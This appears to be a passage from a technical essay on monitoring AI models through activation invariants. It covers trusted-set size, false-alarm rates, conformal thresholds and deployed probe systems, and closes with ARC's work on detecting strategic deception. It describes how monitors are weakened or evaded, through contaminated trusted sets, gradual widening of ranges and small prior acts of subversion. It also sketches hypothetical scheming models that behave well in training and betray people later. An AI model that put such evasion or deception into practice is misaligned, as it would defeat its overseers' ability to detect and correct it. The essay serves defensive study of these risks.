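With 10,000 features that each fire on one input in 1,000, and 1,000 trusted inputs, this is 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 3.7. Ten times as many trusted inputs almost eliminate these violations, but rarer features are much more persistent:

| Trusted inputs | 10,000 features that fire once in 1,000 inputs | 10,000 features that fire once in 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.10 |
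| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.04 |

The features that cause the most violations are those with p close to 1/n, which are rare enough for the trusted set to miss but common enough to appear soon afterwards. Each contributes about 1/(e·n) violations per benign input on average, which is the most any feature can contribute. An autoencoder with 65,536 features, like the one for Llama 3.1 8B, therefore causes an average of at most 2.4 violations per benign input after 10,000 trusted inputs. Guaranteeing an average of at most 0.01 would take about 2.4 million trusted inputs.

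Nobody knows the true values of p, but the Good–Turing estimate can be computed without them. It is the number of features that fired on exactly one trusted input, divided by n. If 3,700 features fired on exactly one of 1,000 claims, the company should expect about 3.7 new features on the next claim.

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains why this works by leaving out one observation at a time. A feature that fired only on claim 412 would have been new on that claim if the other 999 had been the trusted set. Counting the features that fired on only one claim and dividing by 1,000 therefore gives the average number of new features per claim. The range estimate in the previous section uses the same idea.

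Hsu describes the original version, in which each observation shows a single item, such as one word. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, extend it to observations that can show many features at once, and apply it to genetic variants in human genomes. They prove that the mean squared error is at most

W²/n² + (2n + 1)W / (n(n + 1))

where W is the average number of features per observation. In the example W is 10, so the estimate of 3.7 has a typical error of at most 0.14. The proof assumes that features fire independently of each other. Features for volcanoes and lava probably don't, and the estimate would then still be about right on average but could vary more.

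Before it pays staff to check another 1,000 claims, a company may also want to know how much those claims would help. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) addresses this by estimating how many new features would appear in the next m observations.

### More numbers than inputs

The Mahalanobis distance needs the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, which doesn't exist if there are too few trusted inputs. Two points always lie on a line. If the only trusted inputs in the example with neurons A and B gave activations (1, 1) and (6, 6), A − B would have no variance. The formula divides by that variance, so it would divide by zero.

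A set of n points varies in at most n − 1 directions. With 1,000 trusted claims and a layer of 4,096 numbers, at least 3,097 directions have an estimated variance of zero. Most of these reflect the small trusted set rather than any rule the network follows.

Having slightly more inputs than neurons makes the inverse exist, but it is still unreliable. Some directions will by chance show too little variance, and new inputs then get high scores in them. If activations were Gaussian, a new benign input would have an average squared distance of

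d(n + 1)(n − 1) / (n(n − d − 2))

while the trusted inputs themselves would average about d. For a layer of 4,096 numbers:

| Trusted inputs | Average score of trusted inputs | Average score of new benign inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,095 | 22,705 |
| 10,000 | 4,096 | 6,940 |
| 100,000 | 4,096 | 4,271 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,096 | 4,113 |

If Σ were known exactly, benign scores would have a standard deviation of only about 90. With 10,000 trusted inputs, a threshold based on their own scores would therefore flag nearly every new input, and with 100,000 it would still flag many.

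A common remedy is shrinkage, which mixes Σ with a matrix that treats all directions alike:

(1 − λ)Σ + λvI

Here v is the average variance of the neurons, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small number. Every direction now has some variance, so the inverse exists. Keenan and colleagues used 4,409 texts and a shrinkage of 0.05 to fit Mahalanobis detectors to Gemma 2 2B, which computes 2,304 numbers per token in each layer.

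Shrinkage weakens the strictest invariants most. For A and B, a λ of 0.05 lowers the score of the suspicious input (2, 5) from 11.25 to 8.1, which is below the threshold of 9.21, so the monitor no longer flags it. If n is less than d, the formula gives the same small variance to every direction in which the trusted inputs didn't vary, so it can't distinguish directions that normal processing never uses from those that the trusted set happened to miss.

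Projection keeps only the few directions with the most variance, which for A and B would be just the sum A + B. The suspicious input's sum of 7 is exactly average, so its score would be zero. Projection makes the estimates stable by discarding the relations that hardly varied, but an unusual process is most likely to break those relations.

Methods that average over the trusted set can need far fewer inputs. Keenan and colleagues tested functional attribution with 50 to 2,500 trusted images on a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier. The version that keeps the highest class average reached an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 images, five per class, and no version improved much beyond 250 images. However, the method also needs a separate set of ordinary images to guide the changes to the weights, and the result comes from a single model and attack.

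### Larger test suites in software

Ernst and colleagues measured how the invariants Daikon reports change as a test suite grows, using 500 to 3,000 randomly chosen tests of a text-replacement program. The invariants changed most between 500 and 1,000 tests, then began to settle. Only 2.5% of the two-variable relations reported for either the 2,000-test or the 2,500-test suite were missing or different in the other. The results for 3,000 tests differed more from those for all the other suites, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

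Many of the remaining differences were in ranges. With 1,000 tests, Daikon reported that one variable lay between 0 and 92, and with 3,000 tests, between 0 and 99. The variable was an index into an array of 100 elements, so 99 was the real limit. A programmer can see this from the code, but nothing similar would confirm that a neuron's observed range is complete.

*Improving Test Suites via Operational Abstraction* (Harder, Mellen and Ernst, 2003) measures the quality of a set of invariants by its "operational coverage", the average of precision (the share of reported invariants that are true) and recall (the share of true invariants that the tool reports). If 10 invariants are true and the tool reports 12, of which 9 are true, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and operational coverage is 0.825.

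Across seven small C programs, operational coverage rose steeply to around 0.81 as suites grew to about 15 random tests, then rose slowly. The suites' ability to expose known bugs levelled off only at about 53 tests. A suite can therefore support most of the right invariants and still miss many faults. The researchers counted an invariant as true if it held on all the tests available for the program (between 1,052 and 5,542), so their figures don't reflect any gaps in those tests.

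They also tried a procedure that adds a test to the suite only if it changes the invariants, and stops after 50 candidates in a row have changed nothing. For an absolute-value function, for example, a test with x = 5 suggests that the function returns x unchanged, and a later test with x = −1 corrects this. The resulting suites had 19 tests on average and exposed about as many bugs as suites of 29 tests that covered every branch in the code.

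The stopping rule would be less dependable for a neural network. If one input in 20 still changes the invariants, the chance that 50 in a row leave them unchanged is about 8%. In the layer of 4,096 neurons, the 10,000th trusted input still moves 0.8 limits on average. The procedure will run for a very long time if these changes are spread out, but if they come in large groups, it may stop too early, between one group and the next.

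Better tests also don't necessarily increase the share of inferred invariants that are correct. Chircop, Colombo and Micallef (2017), in *Exploring the Link Between Test Suite Quality and Automatic Specification Inference*, built a 1,549-line banking program, wrote a full specification for it and ran Daikon with nine combinations of tests. Daikon recovered 20.5% of the specification with the weakest combination, which exercised 7% of the branches, and 97.9% with the strongest, which exercised 90%. But precision stayed between 27% and 32% across all nine, because incorrect invariants rose from 517 to 2,340 as correct ones rose from 188 to 898.

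In the researchers' example, a test pays 100 into an account with a balance of 35, and Daikon infers that deposits are always at least 35. Their tests used fixed values, and when tests reach a new part of the program only once or twice, Daikon can infer more of these accidental invariants. Ernst (2000) had warned in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants* that a suite that runs each statement as few times as possible may be efficient for testing but is bad for inferring invariants. A trusted set likewise needs many examples of each kind of input.

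### Inputs of a new kind

All the formulas above assume that new inputs are exchangeable with the trusted ones, so they can't predict the violations from a new kind of claim, such as the ones in Swiss francs.

Randomly sampling real claims helps cover the kinds of claim that already occur. The company needs about 3,000 claims to have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a kind that makes up 0.1% of claims. But trusted inputs are rarely a random sample, because people have to be able to check them. Staff can verify a taxi receipt quickly but may be unable to judge a complicated claim for a six-month posting abroad. If they leave out the cases they can't judge, the trusted set is easier than the work the monitor has to supervise. EleutherAI imitated this gap with its easy and hard questions.

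Longer texts are more likely to cause false alarms, even if the model processes every token just as before. Suppose 1,000 trusted texts of 1,000 tokens each set the range of a neuron, and treat all tokens as exchangeable, which is optimistic. By Danziger and Davis's formula, the probability that a new text leaves the range is 0.2% if it has 1,000 tokens and 17% if it has 100,000, because a longer text has more chances to produce an extreme value. The company could collect longer trusted texts, but somebody would have to read them.

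Software tests have the same limitation. Ernst and colleagues generated random inputs for the text-replacement program, which expects a search pattern in a particular notation. Few of these were valid patterns, so the functions that read patterns rarely ran, and Daikon missed many of their invariants. Inputs generated from a description of the notation gave much better results, and the quality of the generator mattered more here than the number of inputs.

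### Anomalous runs in the trusted set

Larger trusted sets are also harder to keep clean. If the model uses its shortcut on one claim in 1,000, a random set of 1,000 claims has a 37% chance of containing no such claim. For a set of 10,000, the chance is below 0.01%.

A single contaminated run can disable a strict invariant. If one trusted claim went through the shortcut and gave neuron 7 an activation of 0.0, the neuron's learned range would start at 0.0, and checking that range would no longer flag the shortcut. Similarly, if a feature fires on one contaminated claim, the invariant that it never fires can't be learned.

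The company could drop the ten highest and ten lowest activations of each neuron, so that up to ten contaminated runs on either side can't widen the range beyond normal values. *Nonparametric prediction intervals* (2022) covers limits of this kind, which use the kth ordered value instead of the most extreme one. With 10,000 trusted inputs, a benign input falls outside a neuron's narrower range with probability 22/10,001, eleven times the original figure. Over 4,096 neurons, the average number of violations per benign input rises from 0.82 to 9.

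Contamination affects a Gaussian model more gradually. Suppose the anomaly shifts activations by s in one direction, where the normal variance is 1, and a share c of the trusted set contains it. The estimated variance in that direction becomes 1 + c(1 − c)s², and the anomaly's squared distance in that direction is

(1 − c)²s² / (1 + c(1 − c)s²)

With s = 6, this is 36 for a clean trusted set, 26 with 1% contamination and 12 with 5%. Making the anomaly more extreme barely helps, because it also inflates the variance. The expression cannot exceed (1 − c)/c, which is 19 at 5%. In a layer where benign scores vary by about 90, a difference of 19 is very hard to notice.

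Keenan and colleagues tested functional attribution with contaminated trusted sets, again on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a backdoor. They added images with the same trigger that the detector had to find. These are the AUROCs for three ways of combining the correlations:

| Triggered images in the trusted set | Average over all images | Highest class average | Highest class average, also comparing size of fluctuations |
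|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |

The decline is gradual because each triggered image contributes only one correlation among many. The version that did best with a clean set did worst when 5% of the set was triggered images, probably because the backdoor makes the model assign all of them to one class. If the method groups images by the model's answers, these images would make up about a third of that class, and new triggered images would correlate well with the class. So a user who doesn't know the level of contamination can't tell which version to choose.

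Images with a different trigger had almost no effect, even at 5%. Functional attribution lost sensitivity mainly to the process that had entered the trusted set, and still detected the other. Random noise on all the trusted images was also mostly harmless, but at the highest level it reduced the second version's score to 0.717.

Keenan and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to realistic levels of impurity. The results support this for a few mislabelled or overlooked images, but 5% may not be a realistic upper limit for a shortcut that the model uses routinely. If the favoured employee submits a tenth of the company's claims, about a tenth of a random trusted set will contain the shortcut. A process that runs on every trusted input would count as normal under any of these methods.

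## Setting the alarm and living with false alarms

Even with a large and clean trusted set, some invariants will fail on benign inputs. The company must therefore decide which violations justify an alarm and how many false alarms its staff can handle.

### From many violations to one score

The simplest rule is to raise an alarm whenever a claim violates any invariant. Suppose a monitor has 1,000 invariants, and each fails on one benign claim in 1,000, independently of the others. A benign claim then breaks one invariant on average, and 63% of benign claims break at least one, which is too many false alarms for the rule to be useful.

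Requiring five violations cuts the false alarm rate to 0.4%. But if the shortcut breaks only three invariants, at least two others must fail by accident to trigger the alarm, which happens for about 26% of shortcut claims.

A weighted score gives more weight to violations that are rare on benign inputs, much as Suresh and colleagues' energy score does with rare features. If invariant i fails on a share pᵢ of benign inputs, the score is

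score = Σ log(1/pᵢ)

summed over the broken invariants. An invariant that never failed on n benign inputs would get an infinite weight, so the company could set its pᵢ to 1/(n + 1).

This sum still counts related invariants several times. If 50 neurons respond to Welsh, one Welsh claim breaks 50 invariants for a single reason. A one-class model fitted to the scores, like the SVM at the end of NIC, can learn which combinations are normal. For example, if layers 10 and 11 always score high together on benign claims, a high score in layer 10 alone is suspicious. But this model needs more trusted inputs and makes alarms harder for a reviewer to interpret.

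### A threshold from held-out inputs

The threshold has to come from trusted claims that the company used neither to infer invariants nor to filter them. The company can then calculate a conformal p-value, which ranks a new score among the scores of n held-out inputs:

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

If nine of 999 held-out claims score at least as high as a new claim, the new claim's p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01. If the alarm sounds whenever p ≤ 0.01, at most 1% of benign claims will set it off on average. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, state the general guarantee that, for a benign input, the chance that p ≤ t is at most t. This follows from exchangeability, because a benign claim is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The guarantee holds for any scoring method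 designed without the held-out claims.

The chance that a claim with a p-value of 0.01 is anomalous also depends on how common anomalies are, so it isn't necessarily 99%. With n held-out inputs, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 held-out inputs.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the held-out sets that the company might have drawn. With 999 claims and a threshold of 0.01, there is about a 7% chance that the false alarm rate is above 1.5%, and an unlucky company would keep its high rate for as long as it used the same set. Bates and colleagues derive stricter p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of users. A company that uses a single threshold can more simply sound the alarm only above the fifth-highest held-out score instead of the tenth-highest. It can then be 97% confident that the rate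 is at most 1%, but it will miss more anomalies.

Sharing one held-out set also makes the p-values of new claims depend on each other. Suppose the company uses Fisher's method to test whether a month's claims include any anomaly. The method adds up −2 log p over all the claims and compares the total with a standard table. At the 5% level, it should raise a false alarm in one benign month out of 20, but Bates and colleagues calculate that the rate is 20.5% when there are three times as many new inputs as held-out ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is safer because, when applied to the new claims' p-values, it still limits the expected share of alarms that are false, on average over held-out sets.

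None of this holds for inputs of a new kind, such as the claims in Swiss francs. Statisticians have extended conformal p-values to some kinds of shifted data, as *ConfHit* (2026) notes, but these corrections require an estimate of how much more common each kind of input has become. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of intrusion detection research in computer security, likewise warns that a threshold set on benign validation data may not produce a stable number of false alarms.

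### Ten anomalies in a million runs

Suppose a model carries out a million runs, of which ten are anomalous. A monitor with a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1% will catch about ten anomalies. It will also flag about 10,000 normal runs, so only about one alarm in 1,000 will be true.

If π is the share of runs that are anomalous, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

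πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Half of the alarms are true when f = πd / (1 − π). Here that is 0.00099%, or about one in 100,000.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 10 | 91% |

Improving the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change this table. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about computer networks. In its example, a small office produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a system that detects every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of all alarms are true. Axelsson also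 cites research on operators of power stations and other plants, suggesting that most people lose faith in an alarm system by the time half of its alarms are false.

The monitors in earlier sections fall far short of this standard. WeightWatch's lowest false alarm rate on ordinary chats, 0.2%, would produce 2,000 false alarms in a million runs, and NIC's rates were higher.

A larger share of alarms would be true if anomalies were more common. If the expense-claims model used its shortcut on one claim in 1,000, a false alarm rate of 1% would make 9% of the alarms true. It also helps if the anomalies share a cause, because the company may need to catch only one of them to discover the shortcut. A monitor with a 30% chance of detecting each of ten anomalous runs has a 97% chance of catching at least one, if its misses are independent. The company could then choose a much stricter threshold to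 reduce false alarms. This doesn't help if the first anomalous run could cause serious damage.

### Every token is another chance

So far, each run has had a single check. If a monitor makes k independent checks, each with a false alarm rate of f, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If f is 0.1%, checking 50 layers once gives a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm. An AI agent that takes 200 steps of 1,000 tokens each needs ten million checks across 50 layers. Even if one check in a million gave a false alarm, a benign run would produce ten on average.

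A Bonferroni correction would limit each check to a false alarm rate of one in a billion to keep the rate per run at 1%. That is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring tokens and layers are closely related. It is better to reduce each run to a single score, such as the highest at any token, and compare it with the scores of complete benign runs of similar length. The company then needs many held-out runs, since even a long run gives only one score.

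Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, show how much the choice of score matters. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes learned only from short prompts, and the researchers then also tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens:

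| How the probe combines tokens | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, first version | 1.88% | 44.0% | 0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, second version | 1.12% | 82.1% | 0% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.0% |

Averaging scores over the whole prompt hides a short attack among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Using the highest-scoring tokens finds the attack, but almost any prompt of that length contains some tokens that look suspicious. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the highest scores removes isolated spikes. The probes also differ in other ways, and one that used the highest-scoring tokens had a false alarm rate of only 1.85% on long prompts, so the method of combining tokens doesn't fully explain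 the differences in false alarm rates.

### Why a high AUROC isn't enough

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform badly at the strict thresholds that rare anomalies require. Suppose benign and anomalous scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their means are far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.99. The detection rate is then 83% at a false alarm rate of 1%, 58% at 0.1% and 17% at 0.001%. In the example with a million runs, the monitor would catch one or two of the ten anomalies at the strictest threshold and raise ten false alarms.

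AUROC also doesn't account for how rare anomalies are. If researchers calculate it on single tokens or short prompts, it doesn't show how false alarms build up over a long run.

A high value can also reflect a difference that doesn't help a monitor. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* tested three ways to predict a model's harmful actions from its activations before it takes them. One separated a fine-tuned Qwen model from its base model almost perfectly, but none was a robust monitor.

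A more useful figure is the detection rate at a fixed, low false alarm rate, measured on complete runs. Researchers should also report how many benign runs they tested. If n benign runs produce no false alarms, they can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes around 300,000 benign runs without a false alarm.

In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 write a short safety assessment of each of its own conversations. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the model flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with that classifier, which also makes mistakes, and a 1% false alarm rate is still high for a widely used model.

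### A cheap check, then a costly one

A company can reach a very low false alarm rate by running two monitors in sequence. Suppose a range check flags 1% of benign runs and 95% of anomalous ones. If a slower monitor then examines only the flagged runs, and confirms the alarm for 0.1% of the benign ones and 90% of the anomalous ones, the combined false alarm rate is 0.001% and the detection rate is 85.5%.

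Running the slower monitor only on flagged runs also saves a lot of compute. If that monitor is functional attribution, which takes 12 seconds per text, it needs 33 hours for the roughly 10,000 runs that the range check flags, compared with 139 days for all one million.

The weak point in this calculation is the 0.1%. A benign run that the first check flags is usually odd in some way, and may look odd to the slower monitor too, so the two monitors should be chosen to make different kinds of mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that errors were more independent between a probe on Claude's activations and a separate language model that reads the text than between two such language models.

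Anthropic built a two-stage system from these parts to block jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The probe checks every conversation. If its score is high enough, the separate model also reads the conversation, and the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the separate model, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries. That figure includes any queries that really were harmful, so the share falsely flagged may be lower.

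Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score instead. They accept prompts that score below the lower threshold, flag those above the upper one, and send only the uncertain prompts in between to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margin of uncertainty was wide.

### Deployed monitors learn from labelled examples

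These are the most relevant false alarm rates from activation monitors in practical use, but both groups trained their probes on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, not on benign data alone. Kramár and colleagues measured their rates on test sets, though their findings guided the probes that Google DeepMind has deployed for Gemini. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes another deployed system, which finds personal data in text using autoencoder features, with probes trained on synthetic examples. No deployed activation monitor trained only on benign runs appears to have a published false alarm rate.

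A monitor based on invariants would probably raise more false alarms than a probe trained on labelled examples. Such a probe can learn to ignore harmless oddities, whereas an invariant treats every departure from the trusted set alike. Even with labels, Kramár and colleagues' chosen probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, such as requests to explain a famous data breach, and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about security. They accepted this deliberately when they set the threshold, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on harmless security questions. A company without examples of attacks can't weigh errors against each other this way.

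### What reviewers can handle

The false alarm rate that reviewers can handle depends on how many items the detector checks. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector of malicious software packages in two settings. For PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, a false alarm rate of 0.1% meant 2.18 false alarms a day. For a company that used 584 packages, there was so little to check that a rate of 10% meant only 1.24 a day. The company could therefore choose a much more sensitive threshold.

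A busy service can set the alarm threshold according to how many alarms its staff can review. If ten reviewers can each examine 50 alarms a day, and the model carries out a million runs a day, the monitor can flag 0.05% of runs. The service could instead have the reviewers examine the 500 highest scores each day, which keeps the workload constant. But on a day with many unusual benign runs, these could push a real anomaly out of the top 500.

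*ADR* (2026) reports on a company that monitors its AI agents in two stages. Of the sessions that reached reviewers, 34% were true alarms, most often exposed passwords or keys. Another 17% were real detections without malicious intent, mostly from the company's own security testers. The remaining 49% were false alarms, largely because the agents were doing something complicated but harmless, such as analysing a large codebase. That share is close to the level at which Axelsson expected people to lose faith in the alarms, even though the monitor had already filtered the sessions twice.

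The harm a false alarm does also depends on what happens next. When classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so Anthropic could accept a fairly high rate of false alarms. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as saying that more than 95% of sessions involve no such switch. A rate near 5% would be intolerable if every alarm stopped a payment or locked an account.

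### Updating the invariants

After confirming a false alarm, the company can add the claim to the trusted set and infer the invariants again to prevent similar ones. This widens any range that the claim broke, which is the right fix for a claim in Swiss francs.

It goes badly wrong with the 80-euro taxi ride that the model approved through its shortcut. The monitor correctly flagged the shortcut, but the reviewer can check only the decision, sees that the approval was correct, and records a false alarm. If the company then extends neuron 7's range down to 0.0, the same employee's claim for 9,000 euros will pass without a warning.

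An attacker can exploit this. According to Axelsson, a known weakness of anomaly detection is that attackers may train a system to treat their activities as normal. For example, someone could submit a series of harmless claims, each slightly more unusual than the last, so that the reviewers widen the ranges step by step.

Narrow exceptions are safer than general ones. The company could relax the invariants only for claims in Swiss francs, instead of widening the ranges for every claim. But according to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), the exceptions that people add to security rules to suppress false alarms accumulate and persist.

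Adding only confirmed false alarms to the held-out set also makes the threshold too high. Suppose the company has 999 held-out scores and raises an alarm above the tenth-highest. If it adds ten benign claims that set off the alarm, all ten score above the old threshold. The new tenth-highest score is roughly the old fifth-highest, so the false alarm rate falls to about 0.5% and the monitor becomes less sensitive than the company intended. To avoid this, the company should add a random sample of all recent benign claims, whether or not they set off the alarm.

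Any update also needs a test that the monitor still catches what it should. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining a classifier to allow more benign requests, then verifying that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content. A company that has never seen an anomaly has no such test cases, but it could make some by training a shortcut into a copy of its model, as EleutherAI did with the quirky models. If an updated monitor no longer detects the planted shortcut, the company should reject the update. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a real shortcut may break different invariants from the planted one.

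## Whether deception would break an invariant

The expense-claims model's shortcut for one favoured employee is a simple fault that the model does not hide. AI safety researchers worry more about strategic deception, in which a model behaves well while people are checking because this serves its own aim, and stops once it expects to get away with misbehaving. A monitor can catch this only if the model's internal processing changes along with its behaviour. The main argument that it would change comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory.

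### The diamond in the vault

In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano describes an approach he developed with Mark Xu to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of finding out what a model knows but doesn't report. In his example, a model predicts what cameras in a vault holding a diamond will show over the next hour. On every trusted input, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. On a new input, the model again predicts that the cameras will show the diamond, but this time a thief might have swapped it for a fake or tampered with the cameras, and the predicted images would look the same.

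Christiano and Xu would first look in the model's weights for an explanation of why it so often predicts that the cameras will show a diamond on trusted inputs. For example, the model might represent an object that stays in place and reflects light into the cameras. They would then ask whether this explanation also accounts for the new prediction. If a thief has swapped the diamond, no object stayed in place, so the explanation doesn't account for it.

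To state this more generally, let f(x) be a number that measures some property of the model's output on input x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted set. For a new input x\*, the question is how much of the deviation

f(x\*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that make f vary on the trusted set, and how much from new ones.

Suppose the expense-claims model's score for approval is f = 4c + 6e, where c measures how far the amount is below the limit, on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is 1 for the favoured employee and 0 for everyone else. If c averages 0.5 over the trusted claims and none of them comes from that employee, E[f] is 2. The employee then submits a claim exactly at the limit, so c = 0, e = 1 and f = 6, a deviation of 4. The comparison with the limit contributes −2 and the name contributes +6, so the normal reason for approval, an amount below the limit, explains none of the increase.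 Real networks rarely split into separate terms like these, so ARC needs a general theory of explanations.

In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's work, Eric Neyman gives two reasons for not simply looking for outliers among the activations. First, outlier detection treats all directions as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour far more than others. Second, the feature that reveals an anomaly might be something like the product of three activations, which most detectors never compute. ARC would instead look for outliers only among the features that explain the model's good performance, so the explanation would play the role of Daikon's templates.

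Christiano also allows for tampering in up to a share ε of the trusted cases. The method then flags a new case if its reason could be left out and the remaining reasons would still explain at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases. Suppose the diamond appears safe because nobody tried to steal it (90% of cases), because a guard stopped a thief (9.5%) or because a camera froze (0.5%). With ε at 1%, the method flags the frozen camera but not the guard, since only the frozen camera can be left out. But if the diamond were safe for 1,000 equally common and harmless reasons, each would account for only 0.1% of cases, and the method would flag every case.

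### Why a betrayal should look different

Christiano imagines a model that predicts videos but aims to increase the number of paperclips. During training, it predicts accurately because it has concluded that it must to survive. Later it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same parts of the model, but during training its answers vary only because its beliefs about the videos vary. Its decision to answer honestly stays fixed throughout training and changes when it helps the rebellion.

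Xu gave a simpler example in an interview with Filan (2023). An AI plans to turn against people from day 50 and checks every day whether that day has arrived, but its training ends on day 40. Any explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, and the explanation no longer holds. The constant result is a likely invariant in the ordinary sense, and a monitor could flag its violation without knowing what the AI does next.

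The drawback, which Xu also pointed out, is that a model trained before 2024 has only seen earlier dates, so its first conversation in 2024 breaks an invariant in the same way.

### The same motive as before

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical of its agenda. He explains why in a sequence of posts that begins with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*.

One of Matolcsi's objections is that harmless novelty also changes the explanation. Suppose a thief sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never occurred in the trusted set. Matolcsi suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill would cause a false alarm, while others at ARC expected that it would take something stranger. Christiano had already conceded in 2022 that the method might flag a creative new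 defence as readily as tampering.

Matolcsi also argues that a scheming model may behave well during training and betray people later for the same reason, which is that it always does whatever helps it gain power in the long run. An explanation that general applies to both behaviours. A narrower one would distinguish the betrayal from the earlier good behaviour, but it would also distinguish many harmless cases from the trusted ones.

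This objection is stronger against ARC's plan than against ordinary invariants on activations, which don't describe motives. If the decision to betray activates a feature that never fired before, it breaks the invariant "this feature never fires", regardless of the motive. But harmless novelty also activates new features, so avoiding Matolcsi's second objection this way strengthens his first.

Finally, he points out that a deceptive model may already have committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion in the trusted set, so its later betrayal would differ less from its past behaviour.

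### Tampering by halves

ARC's answer to harmless novelty relies on having more than one sensor. Suppose that during training a camera and a pressure plate each report a diamond half of the time, and always together, because the real diamond sets off both. If they were independent, both would report one only 25% of the time. If the AI protects the diamond in some new way, the diamond is still the single cause of both reports, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately. As Xu puts it, the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, but may be in the vault for any reason.

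A later version of the idea is to delete parts of the AI's plan and predict what the sensors would show. Half of an honest plan may fail to protect the diamond, but the sensors will then all show that it is gone. Half of a tampering plan may leave the sensors inconsistent, with the camera showing a diamond and the plate showing nothing.

Matolcsi considers this clever but doubts that it can carry the weight ARC needs it to:

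- Nobody has worked out how to delete parts of a plan, or of an explanation, in a principled way.
- A plan with 30 steps has about a billion possible subsets, although he thinks an efficient search could probably deal with this.
- An AI could hire people to do the tampering. Half of that plan probably leads to either no tampering or all of it, and the sensors agree in both cases.
- A thief may be tampering too. If an honest AI defends both sensors and someone deletes half of its plan, one sensor falls to the thief, the two disagree, and the method flags the honest plan.

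ARC accepted the last point as a weakness and had no solution. The weakness seems serious because protecting the sensors is part of a good guard's job.

### Mechanisms that no test can separate

Two mechanisms might also differ without any efficient way to tell them apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with Fermat's test for prime numbers. A number n passes for a given a if aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes for every a, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, because 2, 10 and 16 (one less than each factor) all divide 560. Someone who identified primes only by this test would therefore mistake 561 for a prime.

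Better tests can tell 561 from a prime, so this isn't a true example of indistinguishable mechanisms, and the post reports no known example. But a model might learn the equivalent of Fermat's test without anyone finding a better test. It could then predict a diamond on camera without representing whether the diamond was really there, and no efficient check on its activations would reveal the difference. Christiano estimated about a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable in a sense strong enough to rule out tampering.

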